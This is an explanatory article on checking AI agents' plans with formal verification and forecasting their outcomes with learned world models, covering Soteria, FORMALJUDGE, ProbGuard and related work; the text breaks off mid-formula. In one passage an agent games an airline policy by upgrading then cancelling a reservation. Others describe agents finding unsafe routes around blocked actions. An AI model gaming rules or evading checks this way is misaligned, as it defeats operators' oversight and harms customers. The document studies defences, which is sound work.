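# Learned world models alongside formal verification: checking what an AI agent's plan may do and forecasting what it will do

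## Two questions about a plan: whether it is allowed and what it will do

An AI agent is a program that pursues a task by acting on other systems, such as by querying databases, editing files, issuing refunds or restarting machines. Most agents now run on a large language model, and many write out a plan before they act. A person or another program can then reject the plan before the agent changes anything. To decide, the reviewer needs to know whether the plan breaks a rule and what will probably happen if it runs.

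The two questions belong to different branches of computer science. Formal verification, long used on processors and safety-critical software, proves that every behaviour of a modelled system meets a written requirement. It answers the first question exactly, but only for the system as modelled. Learned world models come from machine learning, especially reinforcement learning and robotics. They use past data to predict how a system will respond to an action, and researchers have proposed using them to answer the second question. Some recent systems contain both. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) describes an engineering platform in which learned models predict and rank, a rules engine containing a constraint solver can block an action, and validated physics software determines the final result.

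### Putting a plan into a checkable form

This section introduces its vocabulary with an invented example. A company runs its website on four servers, each of which can handle 100 requests a second. All four need a security patch, which an agent must install. The company has two rules: at least three servers must be in service at all times, and the agent may not patch a server while it is in service. The agent proposes to take server 1 out of service, patch it, put it back, and then do the same with servers 2, 3 and 4. It offers to run this sequence either by day (plan A) or by night (plan B).

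A state is a description of the system at one moment. For the servers, it might list which are in service and which are receiving the patch. Any such list omits some details, such as the temperature of the room or the number of visitors on the site, and somebody has to decide which details are safe to omit. An action is something the agent can do, such as taking server 2 out of service. A transition is the step from the state before an action to a state that can follow it. A plan is a sequence of actions, possibly with branches such as "if server 1 does not restart, stop and call an engineer."

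Each action usually comes with a tool contract, which consists of a precondition that must hold before the agent uses the tool and a postcondition that is assumed to hold afterwards. In *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026), the agent writes its plan as a graph of states joined by tool calls, each guarded by a condition, so that a verifier can examine every path before any tool runs.

A specification is a precise, machine-checkable statement of what a plan must or must not do. "At least three servers in service" is a specification because a program can count the servers. To turn "Do not inconvenience the customers" into one, someone must say what to measure and set a limit. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2023) treats models and specifications as the main building blocks of the discipline and compares them to behaviours and requirements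 in ordinary system design. Verification needs both because it checks whether the model satisfies the specification.

### How a solver looks for a violation

An SMT solver checks a plan by searching for a case in which the plan breaks a rule, instead of trying it on many cases and watching for trouble. If the solver proves that no such case exists, the plan never breaks the rule. SMT stands for "satisfiability modulo theories". A formula is satisfiable if some choice of values for its variables makes it true, and the theory fixes what symbols such as + and ≤ mean, for example in the arithmetic of whole numbers. Barrett and Tinelli, in *Satisfiability Modulo Theories*, use "SMT solver" for any program that tries to determine whether formulas of some class are satisfiable in some theory.

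They describe the translation from a system to a formula as follows. One formula, Init(x), is true of exactly the states x in which the system can start. A second, Tr(x, x′), is true when state x′ can come directly after state x. A third, P(x), is the rule that ought to hold in every state the system reaches. A violation after i transitions then exists if the solver can satisfy

Init(x₀) ∧ Tr(x₀, x₁) ∧ … ∧ Tr(xᵢ₋₁, xᵢ) ∧ ¬P(xᵢ),

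where ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". In words: the system starts somewhere legitimate, takes i legitimate steps, and ends in a state that breaks the rule.

For the patching plan, the state can consist of a counter c and two yes-or-no variables per server, one for "in service" and one for "receiving the patch". The counter starts at 0 and each transition adds 1. When c is 1, server 1 is out of service and receiving the patch while the other three are in service. The same happens to servers 2, 3 and 4 when c is 2, 3 and 4, and at 5 all four are back in service. A state breaks the rules if two or fewer servers are in service, or if any server is both in service and receiving the patch. At c = 2, the transition formula requires three servers to be in service and the only server receiving the patch to be out of service, so neither rule can be broken. The same is true at 1, 3 and 4, while at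 0 and 5 all four servers are in service and none is receiving the patch. The solver returns "unsatisfiable" for every i from 0 to 5, which covers the whole plan because there is no sixth transition.

If the plan instead takes server 2 out before server 1 has returned, the formula is satisfiable, and the solver returns values that satisfy it, with servers 1 and 2 out and two left in service. The sequence of states x₀, x₁ and so on is a counterexample trace, which shows the approver (or the agent, if it gets another try) how the plan breaks the rule.

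The solver reaches these results without trying every combination. *Satisfiability Modulo Theories: Introduction and Applications*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, explains the usual method with the small formula "a is not at least 3, and a is at least 3 or at least 5". The solver first replaces each comparison with a placeholder, p for "a ≥ 3" and q for "a ≥ 5", which leaves "not p, and p or q". It then searches for true or false values that satisfy this formula. It guesses a value for a placeholder, works out what the guess forces, and backtracks when it hits a contradiction. In this example, it finds p false and q true.

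Arithmetic is used only now, when a second component, the theory solver, checks whether a number can be both below 3 and at least 5. No number can, so the solver adds the clause "p or not q" to rule out that combination and searches again. No assignments remain, so the original formula is unsatisfiable. The process always ends because a formula contains finitely many comparisons, which means only finitely many such clauses can be added.

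"No violation exists" is therefore a stronger statement than "we tried a thousand cases and saw no violation", because it covers every assignment of values, including starting states nobody thought of testing. But the solver must return an answer, and it may not do so in any useful time if the logic is rich enough or the formula is very large. The number of steps also matters, since six queries cover a plan that stops after five transitions but not an agent that keeps patching servers indefinitely.

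For such open-ended behaviour Barrett and Tinelli describe k-induction, in which the solver must also fail to satisfy a second formula:

Tr(x₀, x₁) ∧ … ∧ Tr(xₖ, xₖ₊₁) ∧ P(x₀) ∧ … ∧ P(xₖ) ∧ ¬P(xₖ₊₁).

This one describes a run that starts in any state, satisfies the rule for k + 1 states and breaks it in the next. If no such run exists, and the rule also holds in the first k + 1 states of every run from the start, then the rule always holds. For the company's first rule, k = 0 is enough. If the agent takes a server out only when all four are serving, no single transition can lead from three or more servers in service to two.

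The last condition matters most, because a plan is permitted if it violates no specification in any behaviour that the formal model allows, and someone chose which behaviours to allow. Suppose the contract for "put back in service" allows for the command timing out and leaving the server out. The same plan now fails, because the solver finds a run in which server 1 never returns and the agent removes server 2 anyway. Adding a branch that waits for confirmation fixes the plan. The formula lists the two possible outcomes without their probabilities, so the original plan fails whether the command times out once in ten attempts or once in ten million. Computer scientists call listing possible outcomes without probabilities nondeterminism. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues distinguish it from probability in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). The model defines a set of behaviours, and the verifier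 has to confirm that each one meets the specification.

### What a learned world model takes in and gives out

The exact check needs someone to write the transitions down, which is feasible for a five-step procedure but much harder for the behaviour of several thousand customers. Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, contrasts formal methods, which give guarantees but need an explicit, finite model of the environment, with learning, which copes with large and uncertain environments but gives up the guarantees.

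A learned world model predicts the next state from the current state and an action. This definition is widely shared, and *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 400 works, starts from it. The survey *World Models* (2026) writes the model as a function f with adjustable parameters θ, fitted to recorded transitions, which maps the state sₜ and the action aₜ to a predicted next state and often a predicted reward. *WoW* (2025) describes two forms of output: a single next state, sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ), or a probability distribution from which the next state is drawn. For an agent that works in text, both the input and the output can be plain language. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) prompts the model with a task, the history so far, the current observation and the action just taken, and has it predict the next observation. To forecast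 a plan of several steps, the model starts each prediction from the previous one. A single simulated run of this kind is called a rollout.

A world model's output must depend on the action. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) does not count a system as a world model if it merely produces plausible pictures of the future, because a prediction that looks the same after either of two movements can't help a robot choose between them. In the server example, the model must predict both tomorrow's traffic and how that traffic would affect a site with one server missing.

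"State" also covers less here than it did in the formal model. In *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026), it is the contents of the agent's prompt: the task, a few recent observations and actions, and the current observation. The simulator also has an internal state, which is not available to any of the models. Similarly, a server monitor can show low load on a machine whose disk is about to fail, and a prediction made from the monitor's readings can miss the failure.

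In the safety literature, "world model" can also mean something quite different. Dalrymple and colleagues use the term for a mathematical description of how an AI system affects its surroundings, which a verifier can prove theorems about. Engineers may write this description by hand, as they have done for aircraft controllers. In the server case, the formulas Init and Tr would be a simple example. A reader from robotics could easily think "we verified the plan against the world model" refers to a neural network's forecast, when it may refer to a proof about equations.

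A learned world model is fitted to data and makes predictions, while a formal world model is an explicit mathematical description that can be used in proofs, whether a person or a machine produced it. A model can be both. Dalrymple and colleagues rank possible world models by how much safety each would provide, and they place a trained black-box simulator near the bottom of the same scale that includes engineers' equations. Delgrange proposes that language models write short programs that a model checker can process, and says that these programs act as world models.

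The system in *Algebraic World Model* (2026) goes further and learns explicit rules by exploring small puzzle environments, then runs machine-checked proofs on those rules. The proofs are sound under the rules, but only more exploration can test whether the rules fit the environment. In *What Does It Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) use "world model" in a third sense, further from planning, to mean a representation of the world's state inside a network. They leave the effect of actions to later work.

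### Two permitted plans with different prospects

In the invented company's records, daytime demand has a mean of 290 requests a second and a standard deviation of 30. Nighttime demand has a mean of 200 and the same standard deviation. We assume that demand follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), and we treat each server's turn out of service as one step during which demand stays constant.

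The solver gets the same formula for plans A and B because the formula doesn't include the time of day. Both plans pass, and they would still pass if the company were holding a giveaway that afternoon.

With one server out, the other three can handle 300 requests a second. During the day, that limit is a third of a standard deviation above mean demand, and demand exceeds it with probability about 0.37. With all four servers running, the limit would be 400 and the probability about 0.0001, so the risk comes from taking a server out during the day. If the four steps are independent, the chance of completing them all without an overload is 0.63 × 0.63 × 0.63 × 0.63, or about 0.16, so the chance of at least one overload is about 0.84. At night, the limit of 300 is more than three standard deviations above mean demand, and the probability of an overload is about 0.0004 for each step and 0.002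 across all four.

An outcome is expected, as opposed to permitted, when it is probable given the current state, the plan and what we know about how the system behaves. Plans A and B are both permitted, but Plan A is expected to crash the website before the patching is finished, while Plan B will very probably go unnoticed.

The figure of 0.84 depends heavily on the assumption that demand in each of the four steps is independent, but a day that starts busy tends to stay busy. If demand kept one value through all four steps, the plan would overload the site in every step or in none, and the chance of at least one overload would fall to 0.37. With a correlation of 0.5 between any two steps, that chance would be about 0.67. The average number of overloaded steps is roughly 1.5 out of four in all three cases, so correlation concentrates the overloads on fewer days, with more on each. The chance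 that all four steps overload rises from 0.02 under independence to 0.37 when demand never changes.

So the independence assumption can make a plan look safer or riskier than it is, depending on which event one cares about. Dalrymple and colleagues' discussion of redundancy gives an example where it can make a plan look safer. If two backup components each fail at a rate of at most 1/n, and the failures are independent, both fail together at a rate of at most 1/n². That bound no longer follows if the components share a power supply. The assumption hardly matters for plan B, because positive correlation can only lower the 0.002 towards 0.0004, and any approver would make the same decision at either figure.

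The company could add the rule "demand never exceeds capacity", but that rule is about an outcome, so the solver can check it only if the formal model includes demand. As Dalrymple and colleagues explain, a verifier without a model of the world can check only how a system's outputs relate to its inputs, while many of the rules people want are about outcomes. If the model lets demand take any value, the solver finds a case with 301 requests a second and rejects both plans. If the model confines demand to within three standard deviations of the mean, the night range is 110 to 290 and plan B passes, while the day range reaches 380 and plan A fails. Those verdicts are right, but they depend on someone's choice of three standard deviations, made using the same records that a forecast would use. At four standard deviations, plan B fails too. Probabilistic model checking, a branch of formal verification,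 replaces the cut-off with probabilities and computes the chance of a violation, but someone still has to supply those probabilities.

The example supplied these figures. A real approver would have to get them from a model fitted to past traffic, and small errors in that model can change the forecast a lot. Suppose the true spread at night is 50 requests a second but the model has 30. The chance of an overload during plan B then rises from 0.002 to about 0.09. The exact check still passes the plan because it never used the spread.

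Someone who must approve or refuse a plan can therefore start with the exact check, since a plan that breaks a rule needs no forecast, and then identify what a pass leaves open. They can then choose a model that can predict what remains and use it to forecast the results of the plan and its alternatives, including waiting until night. Before relying on the forecast, they need to test the model's record by checking whether the events it called improbable rarely happened. They also have to decide what to do when a plan passes the check but has a bad forecast, or has an excellent forecast but breaks a rule. Proofs about the learned model itself may remove some of the doubt about a forecast, and whoever is prepared to vouch for the forecast must take responsibility for the rest.

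## Checking a plan exactly, and what a pass leaves unanswered

An exact check needs the rules, the tool contracts and the plan in a form that a program can process, and someone has to produce each one. For example, an airline's agent might receive the request "Cancel reservation RES123". The agent has tools for looking up a reservation, cancelling it, checking whether the passenger has already flown any part of it, and counting the hours since the booking. The cancellation tool does not enforce the airline's policy, so it cancels any reservation the agent names, even one the passenger has partly used. This example comes from He and colleagues, who use it to explain Soteria and tested the system on a similar airline benchmark, τ²-Airline.

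### From a policy document to formulas

Soteria starts with an English policy and the tool definitions. A language model drafts a contract for each tool and a set of policy formulas. People then go through the policy clause by clause and correct the drafts. They make sure that every rule about changing data that can be checked from a record of tool calls has at least one formula. The work took a few hours for each of three benchmarks and produced 24 formulas for the airline, 33 for an online shop and 41 for a mixed set of file, database and office tasks. The same formulas apply to every task in that domain.

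One airline rule requires the agent to confirm, before it cancels a reservation, that the passenger has flown none of the flights. As a formula, this becomes

∀c : Cancel. ∃c′ : No-Flown. c′ ≺ c ∧ c′.reservation = c.reservation ∧ c′.result = true,

where ∀ means "for every", ∃ means "there is" and ≺ means "comes before". In words: for every cancellation call there is an earlier call to the flown-status tool, about the same reservation, which returned "true". The formula is about a trace, which here means the list of tools called, the arguments the agent gave them and the results they returned. Other formulas restrict where a value may come from. An agent that issues a refund, for example, must take the amount from a reservation it has looked up, so it can't make up a figure.

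### A cancellation plan that fails

The agent writes its plan as a guarded transition system. This is a graph whose states are stages of the procedure and whose edges each carry at most one action. Its guards are conditions on the data collected so far. In He and colleagues' example, the agent plans to look up reservation RES123, count the hours since it was booked, and cancel it if the count is 24 or less. Otherwise, the agent will refuse. A busy reviewer could easily approve this short, sensible plan.

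Soteria passes the plan to Dafny, a program verifier that uses the SMT solver Z3. For each state, Soteria builds a formula Σ that describes every combination of values the plan's variables could have at that point. When it follows an edge, it adds the edge's guard and the postcondition of the tool the edge calls to the formula. Where several edges lead to the same state, it joins their formulas with "or". Dafny then tries to prove three properties of the plan.

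The first is that every tool call meets the tool's precondition. If g is the guard on an edge and P is the tool's precondition, Dafny must prove that Σ ∧ g implies P.

The plan must also never get stuck. Each state must be reachable with some combination of values, and in each state that branches, at least one guard must be true whatever the values are. The guards "24 hours or less" and "more than 24 hours" cover every case. If the agent had written "less than 24" and "more than 24", neither guard would have been true for a booking exactly 24 hours old, and Dafny would have reported the gap.

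Finally, every path through the plan must satisfy every policy formula. To check this, Soteria adds records that exist only in the verifier: a step counter, a log of calls to each tool that the formulas mention, and a record of which tool results contributed to each variable. At each end state, Dafny must prove the formulas from these records. On the path that cancels RES123, the logs contain one cancellation and no flown-status checks. The formula requires a check before the cancellation, so Dafny reports an error and Soteria rejects the plan before the agent calls any tools.

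The agent then receives a message naming the rule its plan broke and tries again, up to eight times in the main experiments. Adding a flown-status check after the lookup repairs this plan. For longer tasks, Soteria keeps a library of verified sub-plans for standard procedures such as cancelling and refunding. A larger plan can use one of these like a tool, relying only on its contract. In a comparison on the airline tasks, the planner produced a verified plan in 65 of 68 attempts with the library and 38 of 60 without it. Soteria doesn't accept plans with loops, so an agent that patches servers indefinitely would need a different kind of proof, such as the k-induction described earlier.

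### Checking again while the plan runs

Soteria checks every tool call again at run time for two reasons. Verifying a plan guarantees nothing if the agent does something else, and some plans still fail verification after the last attempt, in which case Soteria continues with the best partly verified one. Before the agent calls a tool, a monitor adds the proposed call to the trace so far and evaluates the formulas on the result. This is quick because the trace is a finite list of known values, which the monitor can search without a solver.

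If the agent tries to cancel RES123 without the flown-status check, the monitor blocks the call and returns the reason. The agent can then look at the remaining steps of the plan, make the missing check and try again. Blocking can't enforce a requirement to do something later, such as reading a file back after writing it. For these rules, the plan check proves in advance that every successful path includes the required step, and when the task ends, the monitor checks that the step was taken.

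In Soteria's default mode, the plan only guides the agent. Suppose the passenger also asks about a second reservation, RES456, and the agent looks it up just before cancelling RES123. The approved plan doesn't contain this step, but the monitor allows it because it breaks no rule. Soteria's strict mode would block the lookup. If someone approved the plan partly because of a forecast, the agent in default mode may still take permitted steps that the approver never saw and the forecast didn't include.

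### How well the check works

He and colleagues tested Soteria on 207 tasks: 50 from the airline benchmark, 114 from the online shop and 43 from Toolathlon, the mixed set. They used four language models and compared Soteria with four alternatives. One had no guardrail, one asked a language model to judge each call, and the other two, AgentSpec and Agent Behavioral Contracts, checked rules at run time without a verified plan.

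Under Soteria, 100% of tasks ended without a violation for every model and benchmark. No alternative exceeded 93% on any of them. Task success, which counts only tasks completed without a violation, was 4.7 to 43.9 percentage points higher than under the best alternative. The table lists the best alternative's success rate first and Soteria's second, in per cent.

| Model | Airline | Online shop | Toolathlon |
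|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 50.0 → 60.0 | 20.2 → 35.1 | 2.3 → 11.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.0 → 62.0 | 38.6 → 45.6 | 2.3 → 16.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0 → 70.0 | 31.6 → 56.1 | 4.7 → 9.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.0 → 88.0 | 46.5 → 90.4 | 11.6 → 18.6 |

The 100% is less surprising given that the monitor blocks any call that would break a formula, and the evaluation counts violations of the same formulas. The monitor also accounts for most of the reduction in violations. When He and colleagues added plan verification without the monitor, violations on the airline tasks fell only from 13 to 10 with GPT-5.4-mini and from 27 to 24 with Gemini 3 Flash. Adding the monitor brought both counts to zero.

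The success rates are more informative, since a system could avoid every violation by doing nothing. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, describes a "verifier tax". In one of the studies, a system blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Soteria seems to reduce the verifier tax by giving a blocked agent a plan to return to.

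How much Soteria helps is less certain. In five runs on the airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini, with three planning retries instead of eight, Soteria averaged 50.8% success and AgentSpec 48.0%, with overlapping 95% confidence intervals. On Toolathlon, Opus completed 30.2% of tasks without a guardrail, counting those where it violated rules, and 18.6% with Soteria. A company that cared more about finished work than about those particular rules might prefer to run Opus without the guardrail.

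### Leaving the translation to a language model

People checked Soteria's formulas before using them. That is practical for an airline policy that applies to thousands of requests, but less so for a one-off task whose rules are in the user's message. Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, tested a language model doing the whole translation. They used a simplified task from PlanBench, a set of planning puzzles in plain English. Each puzzle describes a starting situation, some actions, a goal and a plan, and the task is to decide whether the plan is valid.

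The language model turns the puzzle into a Kripke structure, which consists of states, starting states, allowed transitions, and labels listing the facts true in each state. Each fact becomes a yes-or-no variable, each action becomes a conditional change to those variables, and another variable keeps the actions in order. The language model also writes the goal in linear temporal logic, which is used to describe sequences of states. "F goal" means the goal is reached at some point, while a safety rule would use G, for "always". The model checker NuSMV then checks whether the structure satisfies the formula.

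With GPT-5, this procedure classified 95.89% of plans correctly, excluding the 6.87% of cases in which NuSMV could not process what GPT-5 had written. Counting those cases as failures would lower the figure to about 89%. When Ramani and colleagues asked GPT-5 directly whether each plan was valid, without a formal model, it was right 99.59% of the time and took about a third as long. GPT-4o also did better when asked directly, classifying 80% of plans correctly, compared with 52% using the procedure.

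So on these puzzles, the formal step made the answers worse. That may not hold for longer plans, since the puzzles were easy enough for GPT-5 to solve almost perfectly by itself. Unlike a bare verdict of "valid", a formal model also gives a reviewer something to inspect. That inspection is necessary because Ramani and colleagues found that some of GPT-5's models passed verification without fully reflecting the plan they were meant to describe. In those cases, NuSMV correctly verified a different plan from the one it was meant to check.

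*FORMALJUDGE* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the language model a smaller role. It examines finished runs, so an approver could use it on a rehearsal or an agent's past work, but not on a plan that has yet to run. It reads facts such as prices and dates directly from the tool results where it can, and uses a language model to answer simple questions about the rest, such as whether the agent told the user about an error. Dafny and Z3 then determine whether these facts amount to a violation.

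In their example, a user asks for a trip to Paris with a budget of $800 and adds that, if the agent books a flight, the hotel must start on the day of arrival. The agent books a flight that lands on 16 March and a hotel from 15 March, for $750 in total. This is within budget, but the hotel starts a day too early, so the system correctly rejects the booking. But the formula for the dates only requires check-in to be on or after the day of arrival. A hotel booked from 18 March would pass, leaving the traveller without a room for two nights.

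Across three benchmarks and seven agent models, Zhou and colleagues report an average improvement of 16.6% over language models acting as judges. When they also gave agents the formal results as feedback over three rounds, Claude Opus 4.5 went from 70.7% to 99.8% on their safety measure, and the much smaller Qwen-7B went from 30.8% to 49.4%. The reference verdicts came largely from other language models, so some of the improvement could reflect agreement with those models' mistakes.

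It's also unclear how much of the improvement comes from formal proof. Zhou and colleagues credit mathematical guarantees for their system's lead over a judge that wrote and ran Python checks. But every fact already has a fixed value when Dafny runs, so a short Python script could evaluate the same formula. Asking many small questions instead of one large one is probably the bigger advantage. Zhou and colleagues trace most of the remaining errors to the language model, which sometimes misread the user's intent or extracted a wrong fact.

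Both results suggest that translation is the weak point, and Dantas and colleagues reach the same conclusion from a wider set of studies. On one benchmark they cite, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language-model translations into PDDL, a standard language for planning problems, had the right meaning. They also rate the certainty of the evidence for seven of the field's nine main claims as "very low", because each claim depends on one or two studies in narrow domains. The exact percentages may therefore change a lot, but the translation problem appears in every design described here.

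### Harm that breaks no rule

Even careful people make errors when they translate a policy into formulas. The airline's policy sets compensation at $100 per passenger for a cancelled flight and $50 for a delayed one. In He and colleagues' list, one formula requires the amount to be either $100 or $50 per passenger, and another requires the agent to have looked up a flight that was cancelled or delayed. No formula links the amount to whether the flight was cancelled or delayed, so an agent could pay $100 per passenger for a delay and still count as 100% conformant. He and colleagues report that they corrected some formulas and added missing ones while auditing their results. A company using such a system would probably discover some of its missing rules the same way, after an agent had done something unwelcome.

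An agent can also follow the rules to reach a result that the rules were supposed to prevent. In one test without guardrails, GPT-5.4-mini upgraded a reservation to business class and then cancelled it, because the policy allows business-class passengers to cancel. The benchmark gave the run full marks. He et al. call the upgrade a workaround that the policy doesn't permit, and they note that Soteria would have blocked the cancellation because the agent had never checked whether the flight had been flown. But none of their 24 formulas forbids the upgrade, so the agent would apparently have passed if it had made that check, paid for the upgrade with a card on file, and looked up the reservation again before cancelling.

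A new formula could forbid this, and another could connect compensation to flight status, but somebody has to think of each problem first. One Toolathlon rule protects live systems by forbidding deletions in any partition whose name contains "prod", for "production", so it wouldn't protect a live partition named "customers".

Other harms are hard to write rules against. Suppose RES123 meets every condition for cancellation, but the passenger plans to book a later flight on the same route and fares have doubled since morning. The rules permit the cancellation, but it will probably cost the passenger a lot of money. The airline couldn't reasonably forbid cancellations whenever fares are rising, because some passengers do want to stay at home.

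The check also doesn't show which of the permitted outcomes is likely. The corrected cancellation plan can end with a cancellation or a refusal, and Dafny proves both are acceptable. An approver who wants to know how many passengers will be refused needs information about when people cancel. In the online-shop tests, the rules allowed the agent to transfer a customer to a human after certain lookups. Without guardrails, Opus made the change the customer needed in only 57% of the tasks that called for one, and transferred the customer in 23 tasks. A shop with two people answering the phone would want to know in advance how many transfers to expect, even if every transfer followed the rules.

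### Effects that the proof takes for granted

A proof about a plan assumes that its tools' postconditions hold. When Dafny checks what happens after a cancellation, for example, it assumes that the cancellation tool did what its contract specifies. He et al. list this among the assumptions behind their proofs, and Soteria's monitor checks it at run time by comparing the result of each call with the postcondition. If they don't match, for instance because the reservation comes back with a status other than "cancelled", Soteria aborts the task, since the contract was wrong and the proof can no longer be trusted.

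Stopping is sensible, but it doesn't undo earlier steps, so a customer may be left with only half of a two-part request completed. The comparison also covers only what the tool returns. If the tool returns "cancelled" while the airline's seating system still holds the seat, the postcondition is satisfied and the agent continues.

Errors in assumed effects are easier to see in robotics, because a simulator can show what the formal model missed. *Simulation-Based Debugging of Formal Environment Models*, by Meywerk, Niedzwiecki and colleagues, studies plans for a household robot that carries dishes and cutlery from a kitchen to a table. The formal model contains 59 logical sentences, most of which describe when an action is possible and what it changes. It divides the kitchen into regions and records only which region something is in, while the simulator uses exact positions.

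The method first uses a verifier to find a run of the plan that is possible in the formal model. It then picks exact starting positions at random within the right regions, runs the same actions in the simulator and compares the final states. If they match, it tries other starting positions until it reaches 99% confidence that this run has no mismatch. The verifier then supplies another run.

Meywerk and colleagues found three mismatches between the simulator and the formal model. In one, the simulated robot sometimes dropped an object on the way to the table because of a poor grip or a sudden movement. In the formal model, moving changed only the robot's position, so whatever it was carrying always arrived. This mismatch took 12 simulations to find.

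In the second, the robot's plan was to open drawers until it found a spoon, closing each drawer that didn't contain one. The plan left the drawer with the spoon open, and from some positions that drawer blocked the robot's path. The formal model didn't include open drawers as obstacles, so the plan would have passed formal verification against it. The method needed 11 simulations to expose the problem, which was a mistake in both the plan and the model.

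The third took a single simulation. The formal model grouped several standing positions near the drawers into one region and represented the spoon as visible and reachable from anywhere in it. In the simulator, a small step to the side could put the spoon out of reach. Smaller regions would help, but they would make the model larger and the proofs slower.

We can't tell from these examples how common such mismatches are, because Meywerk and colleagues chose plans that would show the method at work. The 99% confidence is also questionable because it assumes that final positions are a linear function of starting positions plus normally distributed error, which is not how a robot behaves when it meets an open drawer. The simulator could also be wrong, although Meywerk and colleagues expect this to be rare. Even so, the mistakes are ordinary ones, in which somebody described an action's purpose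 and left out its other possible effects.

One remedy is to assume less. *Modelling, Verification and Test of High-Level Robotic Plans* (Meywerk, 2023) describes a check that allows any action to fail at any time and lists every failure the plan doesn't handle. The list is complete, but like the solver's formula, it contains no probabilities, so an approver with a week to fix the plan can't tell from the list which failures to fix first.

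### Adding bounds and probabilities

A defender of formal methods can reasonably object that none of this is a failure of logic. Someone can add a missing rule, or revise a tool's contract to include the possibility that the tool fails. In the server-patching example, once the solver had a rule against overload and bounds on demand (200 to 380 requests a second by day, 110 to 290 by night), it rejected the daytime plan and passed the night-time one.

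Such a proof has one advantage over the forecast, which relied on an assumption about how demand at one step relates to demand at the next. The proof covers every pattern of demand within the bounds, whether or not busy periods come in clusters. But it holds only if demand stays within those bounds, which came from past traffic.

Formal methods can also calculate probabilities. A probabilistic model checker such as PRISM takes a model of a system and a property to check, as *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) describes. The simplest kind of model is a discrete-time Markov chain, a set of states with transition probabilities that depend only on the current state. The property might be "the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is below 1%". The model checker determines whether this is true and can also calculate the probability.

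A small invented example shows the method. A household robot has left the kitchen with the stove on. Each minute, it returns with probability 0.90, stays away without incident with probability 0.08, or stays away long enough for the pot to boil dry, with probability 0.02. Let x be the probability that the pot boils dry before the robot returns. Either it happens in the next minute or the robot is still away and faces the same situation again, so

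x = 0.02 + 0.08x,

which gives x = 0.02/0.92, or about 0.022. A model checker solves a system of such equations, with one unknown for each state.

The answer follows exactly from the three probabilities. If the pot really boils dry with probability 0.04 and the robot returns with probability 0.88, the right answer is 0.043, twice the calculated one, and nothing in the calculation would reveal the mistake.

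*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) estimates the probabilities from recordings of the agent at work. Experts choose yes-or-no facts that matter for safety, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen. Each combination of answers is a state, and the system counts how often each state follows each other state in the recordings. In one example, the agent was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times and turned the stove on next in 31 of them, so that transition gets a probability of 31/184, or 16.85%. Possible transitions that never occurred in the recordings also get a small probability, because a probability of zero would mean they could never happen.

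While the agent works, ProbGuard calculates the probability that it will stay safe from its current state and intervenes if the result falls below a threshold. In tests with household agents, prompting the agent to reconsider reduced unsafe behaviour by 65.37% and kept 80.4% of the original task completion. Stopping the agent instead reduced unsafe behaviour by 93.60% but lowered task completion further. In driving simulations, ProbGuard warned of violations up to 15.84 seconds ahead, using a threshold that produced no false alarms.

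Counting can evidently produce useful probabilities, but they are estimates. If the 184 observations are independent, a 95% confidence interval for the 16.85% runs from about 12% to about 23%. Wang and colleagues analyze how many recordings are needed to keep such errors small. More recordings won't help if the experts chose the wrong facts. In Wang and colleagues' example, the agent must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. A chain that records only "stove on, agent away" treats the first minute and the ninth as the same state, although the danger is much greater in the ninth.

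*SafetyDrift* (2026) also models agents as Markov chains and finds that the point after which an agent can no longer avoid trouble depends on the type of task. Probabilities counted from recordings of one type of task could therefore mislead someone approving a plan for another type. Calculation time is hardly an obstacle, since *SafetyDrift* uses a direct formula that takes less than a microsecond, and an earlier version of ProbGuard that used PRISM took 5 to 28 milliseconds.

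These chains describe what an agent usually does, combining its choices with the response of its surroundings, so an approver can't use a single chain to compare patching at night with patching by day. Probabilistic model checkers can handle Markov decision processes, in which each action has its own probabilities, but someone has to supply those probabilities for every action in every state. If no agent has carried out a plan, there are no recordings of the whole plan to count, so the probabilities have to come from a model that can predict the effect of an action from experience with similar ones.

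## Choosing a model to make the forecast

An approver can get a forecast from several kinds of model. A neural network can compress the agent's observations into a short list of numbers and predict how those numbers change. A language model can write out what each tool will return. A language model can also write a simulator once, as an ordinary program that then makes the predictions. These options need different data and give the approver different things to examine before relying on a forecast.

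### Predicting a compressed state

An image from a household robot's camera contains hundreds of thousands of numbers, and most of them have no bearing on whether the robot will drop a plate. A latent-state model turns each image into a much shorter list of numbers, the latent state, and predicts how that list changes. Dreamer is a well-known family of such models in reinforcement learning. Tamassia, De Smet and Marra (2026), in *Towards Zero-Shot Task Transfer with Neurosymbolic World Models*, build on its third version, DreamerV3, which has these parts:

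- sequence model: hₜ = f(zₜ₋₁, hₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)
- encoder: zₜ ~ q(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ)
- dynamics predictor: ẑₜ ~ p(ẑₜ | hₜ)
- prediction heads: r̂ₜ, ĉₜ and x̂ₜ, each drawn from a distribution that depends on zₜ and hₜ

Here xₜ is the image, aₜ is the action and "~" means "drawn from". The memory hₜ summarizes the run so far, so it can carry information about things out of view, such as a spoon in a closed drawer. The latent state zₜ describes the present moment. The heads use hₜ and zₜ to predict the reward, whether the episode will continue, and the image.

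The model estimates zₜ in two ways. The encoder uses the current image, while the dynamics predictor has only the memory. Training uses recorded sequences of images, actions, rewards and endings, and it minimizes a weighted sum of four losses:

- reconstruction: −log p(xₜ | zₜ, hₜ)
- prediction: −log p(rₜ | zₜ, hₜ) − log p(cₜ | zₜ, hₜ)
- dynamics: max(1, KL[sg(q(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ)) ‖ p(zₜ | hₜ)])
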